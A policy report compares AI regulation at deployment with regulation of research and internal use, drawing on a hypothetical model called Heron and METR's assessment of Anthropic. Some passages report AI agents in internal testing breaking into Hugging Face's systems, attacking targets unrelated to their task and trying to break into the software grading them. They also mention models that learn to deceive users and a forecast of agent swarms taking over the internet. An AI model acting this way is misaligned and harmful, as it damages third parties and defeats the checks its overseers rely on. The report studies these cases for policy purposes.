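# Regulating AI at the point of deployment instead of research

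## How AI reaches its users, and where a rule can apply

Regulating AI at the point of deployment means attaching legal duties to the use of an AI model rather than to its design, training and testing. Such a rule might require a company to identify its customers before selling them access to a model, or bar an army from buying one for certain tasks. Laboratory research stays unrestricted, or nearly so. Much ordinary product law follows this pattern. A carmaker, for example, needs approval to sell a car but not to build a prototype. Other industries are regulated differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must file detailed trial plans with the regulator before testing starts.

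Which pattern suits AI depends a good deal on how a model gets from its developer to its users, and on how much of that process anyone else can see.

### The life of a model

This report concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model by using software to adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

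The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development and deployment into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it its broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Engineers next combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful requests. The company then deploys the system, and afterwards monitors and updates it. The stages overlap, and a model that customers already use may go back for more training.

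A coarser division is enough for legal purposes. Research and development covers designing, training and testing a model. Internal use begins when the developer runs its own model for real work inside the company. Release makes the model available to anyone outside. After release, customers use it for their own purposes. "Deployment" covers both internal use and release, which causes confusion because many people use the word to mean only release.

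A hypothetical model, Heron, could reach its users in stages. Its developer trains it in March, and staff start using it in April. The company offers it to customers over the internet in June, sells it to a defence ministry in September, and publishes the weights in December for anyone to download.

The internal use in April and May is easy to overlook. Kwon and Casper describe how companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Such a model may also be able to change experimental code or start new training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D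 work*. The 26% in that headline is the share of the company's AI research and development in which Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with humans overseeing it. When a company uses a model internally to do AI research, that use is itself research, so a law that exempts research may exempt it too.

The interval before release can also be longer than Heron's two months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post.

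### Four channels

Release is also a matter of degree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier gradient by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from a fully closed model through staged and hosted access to downloadable weights, with the developer giving up some control at each step. It also cites Toby Shevlane's earlier term "structured access" for the middle of that range, where people use a model through an interface the developer controls. In practice, a model, or the power to run one, reaches users through four deployment channels.

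The most common commercial channel is the API, or application programming interface. A customer's software sends a request, the model processes it on the provider's computers, and only the answer is sent back. The provider can therefore refuse requests, limit their number, close an account or withdraw the model. Kwon and Casper describe this kind of access as "tiered, metered, and logged". The provider typically holds account details, payment records and a count of requests. Outsiders can see that the product exists and open an account to test it, but they cannot see what other customers ask. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, note that providers can monitor usage but have only a narrow view of how customers ultimately use the model. For example,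 a teacher and a poisoner might send much the same request to translate a chemistry manual.

Downloadable weights reverse almost all of this. Once the developer puts the files online, anyone can copy them and the developer no longer controls them. The release is public, and outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one behind an API. But they cannot see how it is used, and neither can the developer, who according to Tse and colleagues loses the ability to monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source. A safety fix helps only if the people who hold copies choose to install it. The release is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

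Having a model's weights is not enough to use them, because somebody still has to supply the machines that run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release from access. Running the largest models takes expensive machines and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

Many of those groups would turn to rented computing power, the third channel. A cloud company owns the data centre and lets customers use its chips by the hour. It can switch a customer off, and to send a bill it must know which account used how many chips and for how long. It does not usually look at what the customer computes. The buildings are hard to hide. According to *AI scaling*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre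 has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a building's capacity does not show who is running which model inside it. The same chips can train models as well as run them, and some developers do their pre-training on rented machines, so a duty to keep records on large customers would also reach some research, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

The last channel, the purchase contract, is legal rather than technical. When the ministry buys Heron in September, it may receive an API account or a copy of the weights to run on its own computers. The ministry and the seller negotiate the terms, which can include limits on use. The deal leaves a signed document, invoices and usually a budget line. Public bodies often have to announce their purchases, so unless the contract is secret, an outsider may learn that the ministry bought Heron and what it paid. The notice does not show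 what officers type into the system. The seller may keep logs if the ministry uses the API, but probably sees nothing if the model runs on the ministry's computers.

### Why regulators want a trigger they can see

General-purpose models are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military, or both harmless and harmful, applications. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that one model, Mythos, could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The same search serves a software maker who wants to repair flaws and an intruder who wants to break in through them. A ban on the ability would take it from both, whereas a rule on use can prohibit only the break-in, provided that someone can see how the model is used.

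A fact is "observable" if an outsider can detect it without the cooperation of the party being watched. Heron's public launch in June is observable, since a company can hardly sell to the public in secret. Its API logs are not observable, because only the provider holds them and a regulator would need legal power to demand them.

Outsiders mostly cannot observe what happens inside an AI developer. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches, in a hostile post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic itself concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Inviting an outside evaluator in helps only partly. The evaluation group METR examined internal evidence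 on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the basis for them on trust.

A regulator who cannot see the event that triggers a rule has to rely on companies to report it, and the company most worth catching has the least reason to do so. If the event is visible, the regulator has other sources. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, none of which exists for a model that only staff use. However, how easy an event is to detect does not indicate how much danger there is, so a rule with a clear starting date can still take effect too late.

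### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply, as distinct from the duty the rule then imposes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) makes this distinction for European law, which can require a provider to assess the risks of a covered model during development, before the model goes on the market. Such a requirement does not by itself mean that the law covers models the company never intends to sell.

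Rules triggered by training usually depend on compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute is an attractive measure because it correlates closely with ability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to "define, measure, and verify", and a high threshold spares small developers. The EU has set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and American rules and bills have often used 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

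Compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outdo many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They also ask whether a failed run that engineers restart should count twice, and whether the compute used to generate artificial training data should count at all. By December 2026 the problem had spread beyond small models. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released that year fell below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. The same report notes that the large laboratories generally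 keep these figures secret, so compute is "easy to verify" only for someone with access to the developer's records.

Another yardstick is pre-training loss, which measures how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use it to set common limits. This loss does not reflect what the model gains in later training, and outsiders cannot observe it.

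Rules triggered by a company's internal use of a model are newer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible American legislation that includes some. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), Amodei's proposals include a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. To enforce the wait, someone would have to know how the company's own staff and agents were using the model.

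A rule triggered by release is much easier to enforce, though the drafter must still decide how many outsiders need access before it counts as a release. Anthropic gave Mythos a restricted release in April 2026, but Amodei says the company held it back until two months later.

Use triggers depend on what someone does with a model, such as screening job applicants or choosing military targets. They can bind users as well as developers, including a developer that uses its own unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use triggers are a poor answer to the gravest risks. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect this and may themselves be deceived. Use triggers can also be worded too broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that one Texas bill on automated decisions could have required a small business to write an impact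 assessment for advertising a job on social media.

They prefer a trigger based on the company itself. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The rules can then cover everything the firm does, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff, and a firm's spending changes more slowly than its models. This trigger could miss a small company with a very capable model. Legislators can also combine triggers, and CSIS finds that American bills often pair a training threshold with one for compute cost or revenue.

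### One model, five rules

Suppose that all five kinds of rule are in force, that Heron's developer spent more than $1 billion on research last year, and that the training run exceeds the compute threshold.

| Trigger | What sets it off | First applies | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Last year's research spending | January, before Heron exists | Partly, if the company publishes accounts |
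| Training | The run passes the compute line | March | No |
| Internal use | Staff start real work with Heron | April | No |
| Release | The API opens to customers | June | Yes |
| Particular use (here, military) | The ministry buys Heron | September | Only if the contract is public |

A rule written only for downloadable weights would first apply in December, and anyone could tell.

Small changes in how Heron is trained or released can affect which rules apply and how well they work. If a more efficient method lets the developer train Heron with a tenth of the compute, the March rule may never apply. If the company keeps Heron for its own staff, neither the June rule nor the September rule applies, however capable the model is. Once the weights are public, closing a customer's API account achieves little, because the customer can download Heron and rent the chips to run it.

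The rule that outsiders can check most easily applies from June, three months after training. By then Heron already has its capabilities, and staff have had two months to use it, perhaps to build the next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly says that holding finished models back for safety tests "doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow". The delay may still keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. That is a different aim, but achieving it may be enough. Can rules on the visible stages limit dangerous capabilities while research is left alone?

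## The case for regulating release and use and leaving research free

Supporters of use-based rules doubt that the law should try to limit capabilities at all. They want it to target harmful uses and let laboratories work freely. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) writes, "Governments have long regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made." Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and stands to gain from lighter rules on them.

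The idea predates ChatGPT. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Etzioni, 2018), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, proposed a "middle way" that would spare AI research and regulate applications in fields such as transport and medicine. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) argued that a Californian bill should "Focus on Usage, Not Development". In February 2026 the technologist John deVadoss set out a fuller scheme in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, with greater duties for riskier uses.

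These writers want different amounts of new law. Perault mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws. Howard wants rules for AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. DeVadoss would put duties on nearly every use, though very light ones for the lowest-risk uses. These differences matter when critics complain that use-based rules reach too far.

### Harm happens at use

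Perault compares AI to a hammer. If someone hits a person with one, the law punishes the attacker, and no special rules dictate how manufacturers make hammers. He says lawmakers likewise regulated browsers and websites but not the internet's underlying protocols. Howard compares AI to word processors and web browsers, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them to do harm.

Malware is a closer parallel. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, points out in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), an episode of the AI + a16z podcast, that writing malware is not itself a crime in the United States. The crime is sending it to break into other people's computers. Security testers write much the same code to probe their clients' defences.

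These comparisons work for a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, and even the supporters recognise exceptions. Etzioni's first guideline, "Don't weaponize AI", is a rule on development, because he means that nobody should build such weapons. Martin Casado, an a16z partner, says on the same podcast that rules on development would be worth discussing if someone showed that developers could build something they couldn't contain. He thought in January 2026 that nobody had shown this. In July, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, OpenAI models that were still in internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident does not prove that AI is uncontainable, but the harm occurred before any customer used the models.

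### Existing law already covers many uses

Perault writes that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI." Laws on fraud, discrimination, deceptive trade practices and competition still apply when someone uses AI to break them. He thinks governments lack the capacity to bring cases, so he would train prosecutors and help agencies share information. In Etzioni's example of a driverless car crash, the owner is responsible first, and the manufacturer shares the blame if a defect contributed. Road-safety regulators already know how to handle such cases, so Etzioni would have agencies like them regulate AI and expects that a single new AI regulator would be unworkable.

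There is some evidence that existing law can be used against AI companies. Megan Garcia brought a wrongful-death suit over her 14-year-old son, who had used a role-playing chatbot heavily before his suicide. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.ai, agreed to settle in January 2026. The suit did not require an AI statute, but the settlement came after the boy's death and leaves open whether courts would hold AI companies liable in similar cases.

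Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, agrees with Perault. In an interview described in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), he said that the legal system for cyberattacks was "already working well" and mainly needed enforcing and adapting. His view carries weight because his company was the victim, though new rules on open models could also hurt its business. But computer-crime statutes generally require that a person meant to break in, so they are an odd fit for an attack that a model carries out during a test.

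Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a longer-term problem. When programmers patch old code instead of rewriting it, they build up "technical debt", which makes each later change harder. Governments build up "regulatory debt" in the same way when they stretch laws written for other purposes. In one of the paper's examples, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks.

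Existing law seems adequate for familiar wrongs with an identifiable culprit who can pay. It offers much less protection against someone the police cannot find, or against damage too large for any penalty to compensate.

### Training thresholds are hard to define

SB 1047, the bill that Howard opposed, would have made developers write safety plans for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The most common criticism, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, was that computing would get cheaper until the threshold covered ordinary models. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Anjney Midha of a16z objects in a16z's *SB 1047* that the dollar threshold has the same flaw as the compute threshold, because both base regulation on the model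 instead of its misuse. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more computing time. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do. Its abilities also depend on how much compute a customer buys to run it, which is part of how the model is used.

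Casado goes further and argues that nobody has a stable definition of AI, so legislators can only specify its use. But use-based laws need definitions too. *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, a February 2025 post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that the state bills on automated decisions define AI broadly enough to include much modern software. Colorado's legislature later dropped the term "artificial intelligence" and based its replacement law on "automated decision-making technology", as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) recommended that SB 1047 cover AI systems, not bare models. He then added a note at the top because he had learned from a legislative committee that the bill's definition was always meant to cover systems but had been drafted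 incorrectly.

Defenders of thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. On this view, a threshold can be crude because it only decides which models get examined. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it is weaker now that frontier models can fall below 10²⁶, because a first filter can catch too many models but shouldn't miss the most capable ones.

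### Software and knowledge spread

DeVadoss argues that a licence to train or publish models would bind only the people who apply for one. It would not stop people who copy published weights, and a reckless developer could move abroad. Ramaswamy expects American limits to push the work to other countries rather than stop it, because the mathematics is mostly vectors and linear algebra, which people everywhere can learn.

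The argument about knowledge is weaker than it seems, because a frontier training run requires a vast number of chips as well as knowledge of linear algebra. Copying is a problem for both sides, since a copied model also bypasses checks at an API.

### Small firms and universities pay the most

Perault writes that startups, unlike large companies, cannot put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a compliance problem. If only a few firms can afford to build models, consumers end up with less choice. Howard expects scientists who fear breaking a complicated law to avoid promising lines of research, and he notes that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends on open-source software.

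The evidence for these effects is thin. On the AI + a16z podcast, Casado says an investor withdrew a funding offer because of regulatory uncertainty, and that losing the money would probably kill the startup. He also says American companies are holding back strong open models for the same reason, leaving students and hobbyists to use Chinese ones. Casado is an investor with an interest in the outcome, and he gives no figures for either claim.

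A high enough threshold also removes most of the direct burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and no university laboratory spends $1 billion a year on AI research. Howard's worry still applies indirectly, because universities and small firms build on models that large companies publish. If the law made those companies answer for whatever strangers later did with the models, they might stop publishing. This is a good reason to be careful about liability for downstream misuse, but a weaker objection to a rule that, say, requires a large developer to test its model and report the results.

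### Services can check, log and restrict

DeVadoss also favors rules on use because a government can enforce them. AI has to go through businesses to reach users and make money, so he would put the checks at app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers. For high-risk uses, a provider would verify who the operator is, limit certain features to those entitled to them, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. An inspector could audit all of this without entering a research laboratory.

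The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 already recommends age verification for AI services that children are likely to use, as summarised in Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model can't be made safe for children in the abstract, because what is safe depends on the user's age, which a service can check.

A customer's intent is harder for a service to find out. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, banned fake product reviews, it did not regulate the makers of AI models. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, approves of this in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, because it does not see how a model would distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Identity checks and logs would help an investigator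 afterwards, but they would not reveal what the customer intended.

### Five tiers of use

DeVadoss sorts uses by risk and attaches heavier duties as the risk rises.

| Kind of use | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General consumer use | Open-ended chat, learning, creative writing | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; a published use policy; guardrails against drifting into riskier uses; a way to report bad output |
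| Low-risk assistance | Drafting, summarising | Simple disclosure; basic care with data |
| Decision support that affects individuals | Sorting job applicants, screening benefit claims | A written risk assessment; real human oversight; a record of the model's origins, tests and safeguards |
| High-impact use | Clinical decisions, running critical infrastructure | Testing for that specific use beforehand; continuous monitoring; incident reports; sometimes official authorisation |
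| Hazardous dual-use functions | Faking voiceprints to defeat identity checks | Licensed facilities and verified operators only; a ban if the main purpose is unlawful |

Suppose that after the API for Heron, the hypothetical model, opens in June, an employer uses Heron to rank 400 applications for one job. This is decision support, so the employer writes a risk assessment, gets a record of Heron's tests from the developer, and has a person oversee the result. How much oversight is enough is open to argument, because a manager who reads only the top 20 applications has in practice let Heron reject the other 380.

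Suppose a security firm wants Heron to search a bank's software for flaws and write working attacks on them, with the bank's permission. This use seems to belong in the hazardous tier, so the firm would need a licence and proof of identity. The provider would switch on the attack-writing function for that account alone and log what the firm did. The bank would get its defences tested, and Heron's developer would need no permit to train the model.

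The scheme works well in both cases because the users are open about what they are doing. An employer, for example, rarely has a reason to hide that it is hiring. But a thief can disguise an attack by asking for it in small pieces that each look like ordinary debugging, which belongs in one of the lightest tiers. Classification is therefore least reliable for the hazardous tier, where the duties are strictest, and that tier will achieve little unless providers can recognise hazardous uses that customers disguise.

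### Can anyone list the uses in advance?

A scheme of tiers assumes that someone can predict how people will use a model. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this is impossible (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which might be used in healthcare one day and space exploration the next, and that regulating one use after another would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Ball and Ramakrishnan share this worry and add that future models may make new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity possible.

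One reply is that a law can define a harm without specifying how it is caused. Fraud law has never listed the ways to deceive people, and it did not need an amendment to cover email. The tiers work partly like this, since an unforeseen use can still count as decision support if it affects who gets a job. This answers much of Harris's objection where the harm is of a familiar kind.

Ramaswamy also replies that rules should wait. He says nobody in 1998 could have predicted how people would use and misuse social media, so sensible rules could only come after the problems appeared. Waiting is reasonable when early harms are small and society can learn from them, but it is a bad plan for an engineered epidemic, where the first case could be the disaster. Social media is also a strange example for his side, since Perault, who chairs the conversation, notes that some people think governments already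 tried waiting for the research there and that it did not work.

The objection also applies to rules on models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who tests a model before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting the model might work in and every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist until after the test. It therefore recommends continuous evaluation of AI in real use. This is a good argument against relying on a single certificate, but it does not show that testing is useless. Finding that a model can design a dangerous virus is important even if the tester can't predict everyone who might ask it to.

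Harris sees rules on models and rules on use as complementary. He says that extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model and need rules there, while other risks need rules on applications. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm best known for the slogan, has moved some way towards him. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published after Perault's essay, still begins with punishing harmful uses. But it also suggests that a federal office test models for their ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and to "evade human control", and it would have the makers of powerful base models publish some basic facts about them. The firm therefore accepts that the government should know what models can do, whatever their users intend.

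### Do rules on use reach too far?

Ball argues that regulating AI use can be more burdensome than regulating development, because a handful of companies develop frontier models and almost everybody else uses them. His main example is HB 1709, the 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, even an employer that asked a language model to help draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment. Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead* calls the bill more aggressive than SB 1047, which covered only very large models.

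Ball cites an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that complying with the EU's AI Act would typically add 5 to 15% to a company's AI spending, and 17% at most. The estimate dates from before ChatGPT, when most AI systems did one job each. Ball thinks general-purpose models could raise the cost, since each new use may need its own assessment.

Narrower wording can make a law easier to avoid. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software applies only when the software in effect makes the decision. According to Hyperdimensional, critics complain that a business can avoid the law by having a person glance at the software's recommendation. Advocates then pushed other states to cover any system that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, but a Colorado task force went months without agreeing on what that meant.

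Ball had already suggested a solution in May 2024. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* distinguishes rules on use from rules on conduct. A rule on use singles out AI, like the EU's ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school. A person may lawfully guess a colleague's mood from her face, but using a model to do so in the office could be illegal. A rule on conduct, such as the law against theft, applies to everyone whatever tools they use. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whose views Ball was criticising, replied in the comments that rules on conduct would be better than the EU's approach but would still cover far more people than a compute threshold. They would, but this extra breadth adds little cost because everyone already has to obey the law against theft. The breadth objection therefore applies to DeVadoss's tiers but mostly not to Perault's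 version of the position.

Legislators' actions since then support Ball. Texas dropped the HB 1709 framework and enacted a milder law in June 2025. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the new law as setting a higher standard of intent for proving that an AI system was biased. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but repealed it on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement gives consumers information and certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. It drops the requirement for impact assessments, though Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it still applies broadly across such decisions.

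Both states kept a law on use, so the objection that such rules are too broad does not defeat the approach. Their experience does show that requiring preventive paperwork across a whole economy is expensive and politically fragile. That is a problem for deVadoss's middle tier, whose users include many employers, lenders and public offices. His hazardous tier would affect far fewer people and might survive. The duties that legislators dropped were largely the ones meant to catch problems beforehand. A law that punishes intentional discrimination or gives a rejected applicant new rights applies mostly after someone has been harmed. To prevent the gravest harms, use-based rules will need a few strict controls on dangerous functions, and in this scheme those controls begin when a model reaches its customers.

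## The case that rules must reach development and internal use

Critics think controls that start when a model reaches customers come too late. By then staff may already have used the model to build its successor. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", because how a company uses its best models today helps determine what it can sell next year.

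### What can happen before release

Kwon and Casper argue that two assumptions behind the law on ordinary products do not hold for AI: that a company finishes designing a product before anyone uses it, and that the danger comes from customers. A model that only staff use has no launch date and no customers who would complain when it changes, so engineers can retrain it and connect it to other systems from one week to the next. If an assessor examined Heron in April, the findings might be out of date by May.

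The wide permissions of internal models also make mistakes and misuse more serious. Suppose Heron can read all of its developer's code and hand work to other models. An employee with the right access could redirect it, on purpose or through a badly worded instruction, and the other models would act on the changed instructions. Kwon and Casper conclude that no single checkpoint, such as a filter on requests or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk.

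Checks on customers' identities would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because it involved no customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He heads a rival of OpenAI, and his forecast may be wrong.

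Regulators also need information about a company's internal models to know what to demand, but Kwon and Casper point out that companies would often disclose that information only in response to a legal demand.

These are good reasons to worry about internal use in itself. Critics also make the stronger claim that limits on release do little to limit what models can do. If they are wrong, a government could slow AI development as a whole by regulating release, the stage it can see.

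### How a limit on release could slow a developer

Suppose a law delays Heron's release by a year. Its developer loses that year's income from Heron, so it can afford fewer chips for the next model. It also loses what it would have learned from customers, such as which tasks Heron fails at. Both losses should slow its research.

Delaying sales can lose a frontier AI company a lot of revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a "flywheel" in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. The frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year. At that rate, revenue multiplies by about 1.8 every three months, so a company whose sales all came three months late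 would earn a little over half as much at any given time as it would without the delay.

That calculation exaggerates the effect of a delay, because the company could keep selling its older models and raise money from investors who expect the new model to sell later. Todd's figures show that revenue and compute can grow together, but not how much a company would slow down if it lost part of its revenue. The effect of losing user data is even less certain.

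Meanwhile the staff can still use Heron to write code, run experiments and look for faster ways to train its successor. They might even have more chips for this work, since no customers are using them. If Heron speeds up research by more than the lost income slows it down, the ban on release fails to limit capability.

Developers clearly want to automate AI research. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs" of models improving their successors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile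 article on Amodei's plans. The argument depends on how much this automation speeds up the research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staffing data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies let it use their models for free.

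METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark results into one score. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates of the speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

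METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On the simplest reading, a company that now moves at twice its old pace would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. People still direct the work, and Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

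Some of the supporting evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because employees put little effort into them and because one person's speed is not the speed of a company. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the average researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

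Part of the trend may have another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability across the industry and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, and that an index built on tasks with checkable answers may overstate progress on messier work.

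The redactions mentioned earlier make this harder to judge. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that the public has seen only a cut version. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, though it would also suit a company that wanted to protect trade secrets. The missing pages might not settle the matter anyway, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

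METR did not set out to answer whether limits on release also limit capability, and Anthropic was selling other models throughout, so nobody can tell how it would have fared without that income. Two of the findings are still relevant. Growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and paying for compute is the main way revenue speeds up research. Much of the recent progress also came from models that customers had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Including the newest internal models raised an earlier company estimate from 1.7 to about 1.9.

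Delaying a model's release by a few months would therefore probably slow its developer only slightly. A ban lasting years would slow it more, because somebody has to pay for the chips that run even an internal model. Most proposals to limit release involve the shorter kind of delay.

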